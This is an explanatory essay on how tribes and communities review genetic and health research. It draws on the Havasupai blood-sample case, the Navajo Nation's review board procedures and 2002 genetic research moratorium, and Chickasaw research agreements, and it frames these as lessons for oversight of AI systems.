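# Lessons for AI oversight from community review of genomic and Indigenous data research

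## Why did ordinary ethics review leave communities without a say?

Community review gives a group of people, and not only the individuals who enrol in a study, some say over what researchers do with their bodies and data. Since the 1990s, tribes, Indigenous organisations and patient communities have set up review boards, principles and data repositories to do this, mostly in genetics and health research. Their record matters to anyone designing oversight of artificial intelligence, because an AI system used on a population also affects people who never consented, and the mechanisms proposed for giving them a say are largely the same.

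Communities built these arrangements because the standard system of research ethics had no place for them.

### What an institutional review board checks

Under US rules, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects. Congress introduced the requirement in 1974, after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. Tribal College Journal's *Blood, Lies, and Indian Rights* (2004) describes how these boards work. Each has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody from outside the institution. They review the researcher's application, the safety procedures and the wording of the consent form, then approve or reject the study. The funder releases the grant only after approval.

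An IRB can veto a study, but it has to consider very little when it decides. IRBs apply the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human subjects, which grew out of a statement of principles called the Belmont Report. *Ethical Guidance in Human Paleogenomics* explains that these rules put the rights of research participants ahead of those of researchers and the wider society. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is an individual whose data a researcher gets by interacting with them, or about whom a researcher gets identifiable private information. This definition excludes a tribe, as well as a donor's cousin who did not take part.

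Someone who never took part in a study can still be harmed by it. If a paper reports a high rate of mental illness in a small, named tribe, the stigma attaches to every member. This is group harm, and no individual can consent to it on behalf of the rest. The Common Rule also tells review boards to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A board could classify damage to a tribe's reputation as one of those effects and so leave it out of the review.

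The other gap is secondary use, the use of samples or data for a purpose other than the one researchers collected them for. Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, traces it to guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections. Under the 2008 version, research on coded samples falls outside the human-subjects rules if nobody collected the samples specifically for the new project and the new investigators cannot readily work out whose they are. An IRB then has no duty to assess harm.

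The exemption assumes that the danger to donors is that someone will discover their names. By 2010, it was already doubtful that removing names prevented this. Drabiak-Syed cites work showing that about 75 single-letter DNA variants, plus a reference sample, are enough to link stored data to a person. In 2008 the National Institutes of Health removed pooled genetic data from public access over a similar concern. But better coding would not have fixed the problem for communities, because a vial could still carry the tribe's name after the donor's was removed. As *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out, group harm can arise whenever the group's label stays with the collection.

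A conscientious board could try to track how samples are used after approval. *Community Research, Ethics, and the Impact of the Havasupai Case*, from PRIM&R, an association for research-ethics professionals, suggests listing narrower future uses in the consent form, reminding researchers in the approval letter that new studies need new review, and auditing. Only an audit can catch a researcher who starts a new study without returning for review.

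### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 registered members who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. Around 1990, diabetes affected 45 percent of the men and half of the women. In 1989 a tribal member, Mabel Hanna, took the problem to John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU) who had worked with the tribe since 1963. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the Havasupai probably would not be interested. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), he did not rule out the study, and she almost immediately began a grant application to study schizophrenia in the tribe.

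The tribe's government did get a say at the start. According to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, its council authorised a diabetes study in May 1990, and blood collection began the next month. It is less clear what the donors agreed to. Martin had repeatedly told the council that the research was about diabetes, but the consent form, which more than a hundred people signed, gave the purpose as studying "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". From 1991 a student, Daniel Benyshek, took over the collecting. Because he noticed that people were reluctant to sign papers, he asked only for oral consent, and he told them the project concerned diabetes. (Markow maintains that Benyshek collected signed forms and that they went missing when she changed universities.) In all, more than 200 people gave blood.

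ASU's IRB was meant to be the safeguard. Drabiak-Syed reports that the first Havasupai project the board approved was Markow's proposal on schizophrenia, and that her team had by then been drawing blood for a whole summer. The board therefore approved the one line of research that, Martin had warned, the tribe would not want. The Common Rule did not require the board to consult the Havasupai.

The diabetes work ended quickly. In November 1991 Markow published a finding that tribal members varied too little genetically for genes to explain who had the disease. Researchers kept using the frozen samples. Drabiak-Syed counts 23 papers, articles and dissertations that drew on the blood, 15 of them on schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration. The migration studies supported the theory that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, but the Havasupai believe that their people originated in the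 Grand Canyon. Markow sent samples to Stanford, the University of California, San Francisco, and a commercial laboratory. Some samples reached other researchers with identifiers attached, although the IRB paperwork allowed only the release of data without them.

No auditor caught any of this. Martin learned in 2002 that the genetic work had continued, and in March 2003 a tribal member named Carletta Tilousi went to a doctoral student's dissertation defence and asked what permission he had for using Havasupai blood. She did not get a clear answer. The tribe asked ASU for an explanation, and ASU promised to investigate. A month later, after hearing nothing more, the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from the reservation and announced a press conference. ASU then asked the tribe to hold off and offered to hire an outside investigator whom both sides would choose. The investigator,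 a lawyer named Stephen Hart, delivered a 152-page report in December 2003, with thousands of pages of exhibits. Much of what is known about the case comes from his report, which is better evidence than either side's pleadings because both sides chose him.

Tilousi and 51 others sued in February 2004. The tribe sued two weeks later, after asking for $50 million to settle. The defendants moved the cases to federal court, where the judge dismissed most of Tilousi's claims in 2005. The judge reasoned that the plaintiffs had agreed to have their blood drawn and knew what that involved, so their consent to the draw was valid even if somebody had obtained it by fraud. The plaintiffs also could not rely on the federal consent regulations, which gave individuals no right to sue.

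Claims for negligence and emotional distress survived and went back to state court, where the trial judge rejected both suits on a different point. Anyone suing a public body in Arizona must first send a notice with a settlement figure and the facts supporting it, and the judge thought the letters did not explain the figures. The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed that decision in November 2008. It held that an invasion of privacy of this kind naturally causes deeply personal injury, which a notice need not itemise. A further appeal failed in April 2009. The suits could then proceed, but five years after filing, no court had held a trial on what the researchers did.

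In April 2010 the Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the state's universities, agreed to pay 41 plaintiffs $700,000, or about $17,000 each. The first of them had offered to settle for $45,000. According to Drabiak-Syed, Arizona State University also had to return the blood and the documents derived from it, end IRB approvals for research on the samples, and list everyone to whom it had sent them. The settlement also included a five-year collaboration on matters such as health and education, including a search for outside money to build a clinic and a high school. Getting the blood back mattered most to the Havasupai. Thirty-two donors had died by then, and Tilousi said in The State Press' *ABOR settles lawsuit with Havasupai tribe over blood samples* that the dead cannot complete their passage to the next world while a laboratory holds part of their bodies.

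The Havasupai settlement set no legal precedent on consent or group harm, and the one appellate ruling concerns the contents of notice letters. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, observed that the settlement left open the hard question of what counts as adequate consent for stored samples in genetic research.

### Did the university admit wrongdoing?

Inside Higher Ed, relaying a story from Indian Country Today, reported that ASU officials denied wrongdoing. But the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced in a joint press release that the regents and ASU "have formally apologized to the Havasupai people", and the regents' president spoke there of remedying "the wrong that was done". These accounts conflict, and the joint release is the better source because both parties issued it.

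There were also denials, but they seem to have come from individuals and from earlier stages of the dispute. The tribe's lawyer recalled officials telling him in mediation that there had been no broken bones. Markow, the lead geneticist, called the claims "hysterical", and in the New York Times report excerpted in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010) she maintained that she had permission for wider genetic studies. Her argument is reasonable for the signed forms, whose wording can easily be read to cover schizophrenia, but much weaker for donors who gave only oral consent to a diabetes study. The institutions apologised, but Markow did not, and no court found anybody liable.

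Commentators disagree about whether the rules or the researchers failed. William Freeman, who chaired the Indian Health Service's headquarters IRB for 11 years, told Tribal College Journal that ASU's rules should have been adequate and that the researchers did not meet basic standards. Drabiak-Syed thinks the rules themselves are deficient. Freeman is right about the samples that travelled with identifiers, but better compliance would not have given the Havasupai a say. If Markow had coded every vial properly and sent them to a colleague who had no key, the same migration paper would have needed no IRB review under the 2008 guidance, and the tribe would have had the same grievance.

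### Four ways of getting a say

Communities have tried four main remedies, sometimes several at once. The mildest is the community advisory board, a group of community members who advise a study or an institution. *Tygerberg Research Ubuntu-Inspired Community Engagement Model* (Moodley and Beyer, 2019) describes such boards as the most common form of community engagement in South African research. It says they help participants understand what they are joining. It also reports that members are often chosen for convenience, that a board's budget is among the first things researchers cut, and that without a veto a board may serve mainly as a sounding board.

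Tribal review has a different basis, because a tribe is a government and can make law. Henderson (2018), in *Personal Experiences with Tribal IRBs, Hidden Hegemony of Researchers*, dates tribal councils' role as research gatekeepers to the 1970s, and the spread of IRB expertise among tribes to about 2000. Garrison and Carroll (2023), in *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples*, found that some tribes run their own boards while others rely on the Indian Health Service's. Tribal boards often require more than universities do, including regular reports to the community and clauses on who owns the samples. A tribe can also refuse a whole field of research, as the Navajo Nation did with its 2002 moratorium on genetic studies.

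Indigenous data principles are meant to cover what happens to data after collection. They are based on Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data from and about them, wherever the data are held. The best-known sets are OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), which First Nations use in Canada, and the CARE principles of 2019. Garrison and Carroll describe CARE as high-level guidance that refers back to each people's own protocols, so its force depends on what local rules exist.

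The bluntest remedy is custody, where the community holds the samples or data, or gets them back when a study ends, and can grant or refuse access. Some tribes' laws already treat all data from a study as tribal property that researchers must return. Custody can conflict with open-science norms. Garrison and Carroll report investigators' complaints that journal editors asked them to deposit data in federal databases even when their agreement with a tribe forbade sharing. One tribal leader they interviewed also worried that restricting the flow of information could hurt a whole population.

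### From rungs to results

People usually compare such arrangements using Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which she published in 1969 with city planning in mind. The bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, amount to no participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism, in which people are heard but don't affect the decision. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of citizen power. Moodley and Beyer use the ladder to explain why so much community engagement in research is for show, and it explains this well.

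A ladder that ranks formal roles is a poor measure of what a body achieves. The Havasupai council of 1990 would rank fairly high, since researchers sought its permission and it could have said no. But giving permission did not give it control over blood samples stored in another town. Thirteen years later, when the tribe had no formal role in the research, a banishment order, a threatened press conference and a lawsuit brought an investigation and eventually got the blood back. Likewise, an advisory board might talk a researcher out of a bad study, yet it would rank below a board that has a veto but never uses it.

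A plainer test is what a body could stop, change or undo, and whether there is a recorded case in which it did. That ability is leverage, and a recorded case is evidence that it exists in practice and not only in a charter. ASU's IRB could have stopped the schizophrenia study but approved it. The tribal council could have stopped the blood collection in 1990 but not the studies that followed. The lawsuit undid a good deal by getting the samples returned and the approvals ended, but the settlement terms that Drabiak-Syed lists do not include retraction of the papers.

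## How does a tribe approve, change or refuse a study?

A study involving a tribe usually needs both ethics review and tribal approval. The tribe's own institutional review board (IRB) or another institution's reviews the ethics, and the tribal government separately decides whether to allow the study at all. The National Congress of American Indians, an association of tribal governments, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021) that every tribe has the right to make that second decision, whether or not it has an IRB. A tribe can turn down an ethical study because the topic is not a priority or its staff are too busy.

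The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board does most of the tribe's work of approving, changing and refusing studies. Its history goes back to 1979, when the Indian Health Service (IHS), the federal agency that provides health care to members of recognised tribes, set up an IRB for the Navajo area. By 1993 the Nation and the IHS were running a joint board. The Navajo Nation Council passed a research code in October 1995, and the tribe's own board began reviewing proposals in January 1996.

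In Relias Media's *Tribal IRBs shape research in native populations*, William Freeman, the former chair of the IHS headquarters IRB, says the Navajo Nation set up its own IRB because of a dispute over a 1993 hantavirus outbreak in the Four Corners region. Federal disease investigators published papers naming the affected Navajo chapters, which are the Nation's local communities. Navajo health officials objected, and Freeman suggested writing "Community A" and "Community B" instead, but the researchers printed the names anyway. The joint board was already operating by then, so the outbreak probably sped up a change that had already begun.

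The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board remains partly federal. Its membership list shows that the Nation's president, a committee of the Nation's council, and the IHS each appoint members. Beverly Becenti-Pigman writes in *Message from Chair* that the board also serves as the IRB for the Navajo Area IHS. A researcher therefore cannot avoid the board's review by recruiting patients at a federal clinic.

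### From first contact to a permit

The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board's *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators* divide the process into twelve phases. A researcher starts with a one-page letter of intent and an abstract, which must state the expected benefits to participants, to the Navajo Nation and to the researcher personally. Staff reply with the application form and a copy of the research code.

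The researcher must then meet the chapters, school boards or clinic administrators in the places where the study will run and get resolutions supporting it. The researcher must also find a tribal programme that will receive the results and whose administrators will write a letter of support. These steps come before the board considers the proposal, so a study can fail because no chapter wants it.

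Staff check the finished application and hold it back if anything is missing. The form puts the sections on community involvement and benefits to the Nation before the description of the research. The attachments include the budget, approvals from other IRBs and letters from the heads of IHS units. At the meeting, the researcher has ten minutes to summarise the study and then takes questions. The board deliberates in private and calls the researcher back to hear the decision. If members want more documents or an outside expert's opinion, the researcher returns at the next meeting. After the board approves a study verbally, the researcher waits a month for the written permit, which lasts one year and carries conditions.

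Other tribes arrange the steps differently. One health professional interviewed by Garrison and Carroll described tribes where a proposal first needs a resolution from a health committee or a chapter before it goes to the tribal council. Under the Pascua Yaqui Tribe's 2008 ordinance, a review committee that includes an elder negotiates the research agreement and makes a recommendation, but the Tribal Council decides.

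Institutions inside a tribe can add their own layer of review. Diné College's *Navajo Nation IRB* (2025) requires outsiders who want to run a study at this Navajo college to get approval from their own institution, then from a college office, then from the Navajo board. The college also has its own IRB. Its *IRB Procedures Manual* (2025) reserves two seats for community members from outside the college, though federal rules require only one outsider, and two for people who know the Navajo language and traditional teachings.

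If a study uses the facilities, staff or resources of the Indian Health Service (IHS), the agency's *Human Subjects Research Protections* requires the researcher to submit the tribe's formal written approval with the original application. A tribal council can approve the study by resolution or delegate the decision to a research committee or health official. The head of the clinic must also confirm that the study will not significantly divert resources from patients; otherwise, the researcher must analyse what the local population would gain in return. If the study carries more than minimal risk, an IHS national board reviews it after the area board has finished.

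### After the permit

The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board continues to oversee a study after approving it. Researchers file a progress report every quarter and a longer one each year. They need the board's agreement to change the protocol, and they must apply sixty days before their permit expires if they want to continue the study.

After collecting the data, the researcher presents preliminary findings to the board and then holds a work session with the partner programme, whose staff can add their own interpretations to the report. The board approves a final report and a plan for telling the community about the results. The researcher then gives the data to a Navajo programme. Under the guidelines, journal publication comes after these steps and is optional. Board members have a month to read a manuscript and send comments, then the author revises it and the board takes a final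 vote. Approval needs five votes, not counting the chair's. Conference abstracts also need approval, and the board recommends presenting the same material locally first.

This creates a lot of routine work. The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) for November 18 lists 42 quarterly reports, 21 returning items, six manuscripts and four new studies. Seventeen of the quarterly reports came from one investigator, who mostly runs vaccine and infection studies, and one of those was for an infant vaccine trial with a 1997 file number. The returning items included a request to widen a diabetes project's age range from 9–14 to 8–15. One researcher asked permission to give a talk at Stanford the next day, and another was closing a study and had attached the data on a thumb drive.

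If the board divided a nine-to-five meeting equally among all 73 items, each would get under seven minutes. Members presumably accept most quarterly reports with little discussion. The agenda lists requests but not outcomes, except to note that at its October meeting the board postponed a decision on a serious adverse event, a case of acute low blood oxygen.

New proposals made up only four of the 73 items. Most of the board's work is supervision, which was missing in the Havasupai case. Under the Navajo system, a researcher could secretly switch from studying diabetes to studying schizophrenia only by omitting the new work from every quarterly report and then publishing without the required vote. That is still possible, but the researcher would find it hard to claim they had misread a consent form.

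### Why researchers have to comply

A tribe's first recourse is its own law. The Navajo research code lets the board rescind a permit, narrow its scope, or ask the Navajo courts for an injunction. The courts can impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000, plus damages. That penalty is small compared with a federal research grant, and losing access is the more serious threat. Freeman told Relias Media that a tribal government can bar researchers from its reservation, which in effect ends the study.

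A tribe's power to approve, change or refuse a study depends on territory and on a government that outsiders recognise. *Indigenous Peoples and research* counts 574 federally recognised peoples and more than 60 recognised by states. It argues that sovereignty does not come from recognition, but that peoples without recognition have a harder time dealing with universities and companies.

Control of a clinic can partly make up for this. The Waianae Coast Comprehensive Health Center in Hawaii serves Native Hawaiians, who have no federally recognised government. Its review committee and IRB cannot stop research elsewhere in the community, but they can refuse any study that needs the health centre. Many recognised tribes have the same power, which *Self-Determination in Health Research* traces to a 1975 law that lets tribes contract with the federal government to run their own health services.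 Researchers who want patients, records or nursing time must then deal with the tribe as the owner.

The federal Common Rule adds support by deferring to research laws that tribes pass. The National Congress of American Indians points to two provisions. One lets tribes pass research laws stricter than the federal regulation and requires federally funded researchers to follow them. The other exempts tribes from the single-IRB requirement, under which one board normally reviews a study for all its US sites. Without that exemption, a university in another state could review the ethics of a study on the Navajo reservation without the Navajo board taking part. Both provisions refer to law passed by the tribe's official governing body, so a tribe with a written code has a firmer claim than one that relies on custom or the word of a programme director.

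Universities can also require their own staff to get a tribe's approval. In February 2016, six years after settling with the Havasupai, the Arizona Board of Regents adopted a tribal consultation policy for the state's three public universities. Under this policy, the University of Arizona (2021) requires documented consultation and approval for work on tribal land, and for work elsewhere if tribal members take part and the results may foreseeably have implications for a specific tribe. For human research, the university's human subjects office requires proof of the tribe's approval before any work begins. Talking to an inter-tribal organisation or to individual members does not replace approval by the tribe's government.

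The policy closes much of the gap in oversight that left the Havasupai unprotected. It covers genetic tests on samples labeled by tribe when the results may lead to conclusions about that tribe, and it can apply even when the university decides that a project is not human research. Its standard of evidence is looser, since an email of support can count. For projects outside human research, the investigator keeps the paperwork, which the university may ask to audit. The regents could also repeal the policy, but they have no vote on a tribe's research code.

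### Research agreements

A signed agreement turns these expectations into obligations that still apply after the data leave the reservation. The best account of what tribes want in these agreements comes from Garrison and Carroll, who interviewed 42 tribal leaders, health professionals and policy experts between June 2016 and May 2018. Thirty-seven of them were affiliated with a tribe.

Several interviewees described similar terms, under which the tribe owns the data, researchers must get permission again before any secondary use, and the tribe reviews every paper, poster and talk before release. One health professional called this review "the essence of control that ownership implies". One policy expert's tribe also preferred that researchers return or destroy the data when the study ends. Another policy expert argued that the university must sign as well as the scientist, because researchers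 move away or die and the institution will still have the samples.

The same expert described an agreement that made the tribe and the university joint owners and controllers, so that "either one can stop a research project". On paper, this gives the tribe more power than an IRB's initial veto, since the tribe could stop a study halfway through, after the researchers have spent money and enrolled people. In the interview, the expert did not mention anyone using the clause to stop a project, but it may still influence researchers who know about it.

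The interviews are better evidence of what agreements contain than of how well they work. Garrison and Carroll recruited people who had already spoken or written publicly about genetic research with Indigenous peoples, mostly in the western United States. Many tribal leaders declined to take part because they did not feel qualified to discuss genetics and data sharing. Garrison also sits on the Navajo board, and so knows the subject well but is hardly neutral.

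Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Extending the CARE Principles from tribal research policies to benefit sharing*, analysed research laws, policies and administrative documents from 26 tribal nations. They found that tribes mostly use these policies to ask for benefits: researchers should return findings, acknowledge Indigenous contributions, support the tribe economically and promote health. Some tribes claim a share of royalties. Coverage was uneven, and Garrison and Carroll's interviewees likewise described missing rules on the storage and reuse of genomic data. These 26 nations make up under five percent of the federally recognised total, and the ones with documents to analyse are probably better organised than the rest.

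The Chickasaw Nation in Oklahoma has gone further than most. *Tribal Approaches to Human Subjects Research Protections*, by Saunkeah and Peercy, describes the system they help to run. The Nation created a review board in 1998 and registered it as an IRB in 2004. Its investigator agreement gives the Nation sole ownership of all data and findings. Consent forms must name specific uses because the board does not accept broad consent to future research, so it would have rejected the Havasupai form, which used the phrase "behavioral/medical disorders". Permission to use the data also has an expiry date.

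### Refusals and redesigned studies

The clearest documented change concerns money. In 2003 Johns Hopkins University asked the Navajo Nation for permission to test a children's vaccine and offered the Indian Health Service (IHS) the test vaccine free of charge. According to Maldonado's *Navajo Nation IRB/Research Protocols*, the Nation negotiated two further years of free vaccine for everyone, which saved the IHS several hundred thousand dollars. The Nation could negotiate because Johns Hopkins needed its permission. The account is specific, but Maldonado was an archaeologist in the Nation's historic preservation department writing a guide for university researchers, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Nothing in it suggests that the scientific design changed.

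Maldonado also reported that the Navajo board was reluctant to permit more health studies that involved drawing blood. That reluctance did not lead to a general ban like the Nation's moratorium on genetic research. The board's 2025 agenda includes several trials that measure immune responses to vaccines, which normally requires blood samples.

Mary Frances Oneha of the Waianae health centre in Hawaii told Relias Media that the centre's reviewers were known as "the committee that said no". Researchers often had not thought about the demands on the centre's staff, or wanted to study a condition the community did not consider a priority. An ordinary IRB would seldom refuse a study on either ground. Oneha did not name or count the rejected proposals, but her account is first-hand testimony that a community body regularly stopped research.

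Some studies changed without being refused. Freeman mentioned an organ donation study that improved after a tribal review and a university IRB each raised issues, though he did not say what the researchers changed. Garrison and Carroll cite a group that had planned to work on pharmacogenomics, the study of how genes affect responses to drugs. Out of respect for the community's priorities, the researchers turned first to epigenetics and the social causes of ill health. That is a much bigger change than adding a paragraph to a consent form, and it seems to have come from discussion rather than a veto.

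This list is short for a system that has operated for decades, partly because refusals leave few traces. A rejected proposal does not produce a paper, and a researcher who fails to get a chapter resolution may never reach the board's agenda. The thin record is therefore poor evidence that tribes rarely refuse. With so few records, no one can say how often they refuse or whether they refuse the right studies.

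A researcher whose study is refused has little recourse. The Navajo code lets the researcher request reconsideration within thirty days on the grounds that there is new information, circumstances have changed, or the board failed to follow its own procedures. Researchers can ask again later, but the National Congress of American Indians tells them that a tribe's decision is final, however important they think the study is.

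### Delay, cost and duplicated review

Tribal review takes time, and its defenders mostly accept this. In its answers to researchers' questions, the National Congress of American Indians tells an academic worried about missing a promotion that the tribe probably does not care about the promotion, that some universities have begun to take the extra time into account, and that the academic might do some faster projects on the side. It tells a researcher who has found a grant due in two weeks not to apply before getting the tribe's approval.

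The known waits for the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board add up to several months. The board asks for twelve copies of a proposal two months before the meeting. The permit takes another month after approval, and manuscript review at the end of the study takes at least a month. The board does not offer the expedited review that other IRBs use for low-risk studies. Gathering chapter resolutions takes additional time and has no fixed length.

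In practice, a study can get a hearing sooner than the rules suggest. The four new studies on the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board's November 2025 agenda had all arrived between November 3 and 7, so they waited about two weeks at most. But at the same meeting, an environmental health project asked to continue for a year that had already begun in July. The researchers may have caused that delay themselves, since they were also submitting quarterly reports from 2024.

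One researcher also complained to the National Congress that a tribe wanted a fee for IRB review and at least 30 percent of the grant. The organisation replies that tribes can make such demands, and that a tribe doing part of the work needs funding like any other partner. This is fair where tribal staff recruit participants or collect data. It is a less convincing argument for a flat percentage, which doesn't depend on how much work a study creates. These charges will be hardest on small projects and student research.

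Part of the problem with duplicated review is the order of approvals. A study in an IHS clinic may need approval from a university IRB, one or two IHS boards and the tribe. One of Garrison and Carroll's interviewees said that their university's IRB would not approve a study until the tribe had. Freeman said that many tribal IRBs want to see the university's approval before they look at a proposal. A researcher who needs approval from both kinds of board is stuck unless one agrees to approve conditionally. The institutions could resolve this by talking to each other, without weakening anyone's protection.

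Tribal and outside reviews overlap less in substance. A policy expert told Garrison and Carroll that outside IRBs don't really consider local priorities. Having two boards correct the same consent form is wasteful, but only the tribal board is likely to ask whether the clinic can spare a nurse. Full tribal review is harder to justify for low-risk studies. According to the National Congress, many tribes have no exempt category, so even a survey that a university exempts from IRB review may need full tribal review.

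### Who controls the findings?

Pre-publication review is harder to defend than delay, because it gives a government power over what scholars may publish about it. Under the Chickasaw policy that Saunkeah and Peercy describe, the Nation has 45 days to respond to any paper, talk or thesis, and silence does not count as approval. Publications must be consistent with the "goals, intent and interests" of the Nation. Even studies exempt from IRB review need this clearance. A non-disparagement clause in the investigator agreement also forbids either side from doing anything that could reasonably be expected to bring the other unfavourable publicity. Read literally, the clause would cover an accurate report that a tribal clinic was performing badly.

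The Navajo code also requires approval of manuscripts. Its criteria include technical validity, readability and consistency with the code's goals. The board's mandate is broad enough that it may also require review of investigative journalism, which no university IRB would attempt.

Tribes have good reasons to want this power. The National Congress of American Indians calls harm from unapproved publication the most common bad outcome of research with tribes. In Relias Media, Freeman gives the example of a 1970s study of alcoholism in Barrow, Alaska. Newspapers in the eastern United States reported the results, many residents felt stigmatised, and the town had trouble selling development bonds on Wall Street.

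Many of the changes that tribes ask for would also do little harm to the science. Replacing chapter names with letters would have left the main hantavirus findings intact. The Chickasaw board tells authors not to generalise from a study's participants to the whole tribe, advice that a good statistical reviewer would also give. The Indian Health Service requires tribal approval for manuscripts with findings about specific tribes even when the authors leave out the names, presumably because readers can often guess which tribe is meant.

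These replies work for careless or needlessly identifying papers, but not for a finding that is correct, useful to tribal members and embarrassing to their government. The tribal leader who warned Garrison and Carroll about controlling the flow of information had a version of this problem in mind, that leaders can use the same power to protect a community from stigma and to keep it uninformed. None of the cases above involves a tribe suppressing a sound result, but a suppressed result would not appear in print. A narrower rule could require the tribe to name the harm it expects and propose wording to avoid it, with a deadline after which the author may publish. That would have been enough to settle the hantavirus dispute. The Chickasaw rule against passive approval, by contrast, lets a tribe block a paper without giving a reason.

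## What happened when the Navajo Nation stopped genetic research?

The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board normally judges one study at a time, but in 2002 the Nation suspended all human genetics research until it had rules for it. In May 2026 a working group was still drafting those rules. The years in between give some evidence of what an outright refusal can and cannot stop.

### The 2002 moratorium

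The best record of how the moratorium began is in a later bill, the Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services and Naabik’íyáti’* (2024). At a work session with the review board in August 2001, the Council's Health and Social Services Committee told the board to prohibit all genetic research, and to develop educational material for the public before the Nation wrote a policy.

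The committee approved the moratorium in April 2002, and a second resolution endorsed it that year. The moratorium covers "genetic research studies conducted within the jurisdiction of the Navajo Nation" and lasts until the Council amends the Nation's research code. The condition does not specify what the amendment must contain. An amendment in 2002 renamed the code, but nobody seems to have thought this ended the moratorium. In practice the Nation is waiting for an amendment that regulates genetics. There is no deadline, so if the Council does nothing, the research stays stopped.

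*Weaving the Strands of Life (Iiná Bitł’ool)* (Begay, Garrison and colleagues, 2020) describes long consultations with tribal leaders, traditional healers, and Navajo people with medical and scientific training before the Navajo Nation stopped genetic research. They all worried that the Nation had no guidelines for judging genetic studies that might conflict with the values of the Diné, as the Navajo call themselves. The healers, who had a lot of influence, hold that a human being is sacred, DNA included, and that nobody should manipulate DNA without a beneficial outcome.

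Claw, Dundas and colleagues (2021) point out in *Perspectives on Genetic Research* that the Navajo Nation adopted its moratorium before the Havasupai learned what had happened to their blood, so the Havasupai case did not prompt it. They think the Havasupai lawsuit may later have delayed discussion of genetics until the suit was resolved.

### Did the research stop?

Begay and colleagues searched for every genetic study that had used samples or data from Navajo people. They found 79, published between 1925 and 2018 and involving at least 13,355 people. The number of papers rose from the late 1980s, peaked around 2002, and fell steeply after 2005. Begay and colleagues conclude that the moratorium deterred researchers.

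The moratorium probably did reduce the number of Navajo studies. DNA sequencing improved enormously after 2003, so without a moratorium one would expect more studies, not fewer. But there is no comparison with other tribes, and the Havasupai dispute gave geneticists a separate reason to avoid Native American samples. The reviewers also had some stake in the answer, since four of the eight belonged to the review board that approved their manuscript before publication.

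The research did not stop completely. Twenty-five of the 79 papers appeared after the moratorium, 18 of them on human genetics and seven on bacteria or viruses.

| Approval cited in the paper | All 79 papers | The 25 papers after the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Tribal and academic | 10 | 7 |
| Academic only | 17 | 10 |
| Tribal only | 7 | 0 |
| None | 45 | 8 |

Eighteen of the 25 later papers cited no tribal approval. Even if those 18 included all seven papers on bacteria and viruses, at least 11 of them were on human genetics.

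These 11 papers did not necessarily all violate the moratorium. A paper can appear long after the blood was drawn. In 2006, for example, researchers traced a disease that destroys the liver to the gene MPV17, using eight Navajo samples from earlier studies. Some work on ancient migration may have used blood frozen since the 1960s. A study of Navajo patients at a city hospital would also fall outside the moratorium's wording. Some researchers may also have had an approval that they did not mention, although this explanation is more plausible for papers from before 1991, when journals rarely expected such a statement.

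The review shows how research can get around a tribe's territorial control. Researchers collected samples only on the Navajo Nation in 30 of the 79 studies, only off it in 16, and in both places in 14. The other 19 did not give a location. Nineteen studies reused existing data or samples. These figures go back to 1925, so they don't show how often researchers collected samples off the Navajo Nation or reused existing material after 2002.

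A moratorium can do little about data that have already left the Nation's control. In the 1990s the FBI sponsored a project to build DNA profiles of 50 populations, including 187 Navajo people, and the data became public. In 2012 a team used them to study familial searching, where police look for relatives of whoever left DNA at a crime scene. The team found that Navajo profiles were unusually similar to each other at some of the markers, so a search could wrongly lead police to more Navajo families. The researchers did not need a Navajo permit to use the data. However, Navajo people would probably want to know about this finding, and a moratorium that covered every dataset could have prevented it.

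The moratorium affected a particular line of research in two known cases. The first concerns severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), an inherited disorder that leaves babies unable to fight infections. It affects about one in 2,000 births among the Navajo and related peoples. In 2002 researchers published the mutation that causes it, and they later tested a newborn screening programme on the reservation. Begay and colleagues report that the investigators took care to stay within the moratorium. Screening for SCID is now routine across the United States.

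The other is the Navajo Birth Cohort Study, which examines how uranium exposure affects pregnant women and their children. Denetclaw names it as one of the studies affected by the ban in *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research*, a Navajo Times report on a 2017 workshop. The study had enrolled participants by then, so the moratorium presumably restricted its genetic work without stopping the study. Denetclaw calls the moratorium a recurring barrier to research on cancer and uranium.

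### What Navajo people knew and wanted

Claw and colleagues surveyed Navajo people between November 2018 and March 2019, at public meetings, house to house and online, and analysed 690 responses. Sixty-three percent of respondents had not heard of the moratorium. When asked whether the Nation should lift it, 46 percent were unsure, 36 percent said yes and 18 percent said no.

These percentages are not good estimates of Navajo opinion. The researchers used a convenience sample, surveying whoever they could reach. It overrepresented women, people from the Northern Agency (one of the Nation's five regions), and people living on the Nation, who made up 76 percent of the sample but 47 percent in census data. The survey was only in English, which probably excluded many elders. Respondents with traditional Navajo beliefs were more likely to strongly agree that their beliefs ruled out donating samples,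 although beliefs made no significant difference to views on the moratorium itself. The question about lifting the moratorium came at the end, after questions about studying local diseases and protecting participants, which may have made genetic research sound more attractive.

It is hard to know which way the sample skewed the awareness figure. People who attend council meetings probably follow tribal politics more than most, but the survey underrepresented Navajo people living elsewhere, who were more likely to have heard of the moratorium. Either way, a large share of the people the moratorium was supposed to protect did not know it existed, even though the committee had asked for public education in 2001. In their written comments, respondents most often asked for more information, and one wondered "why it's been this long".

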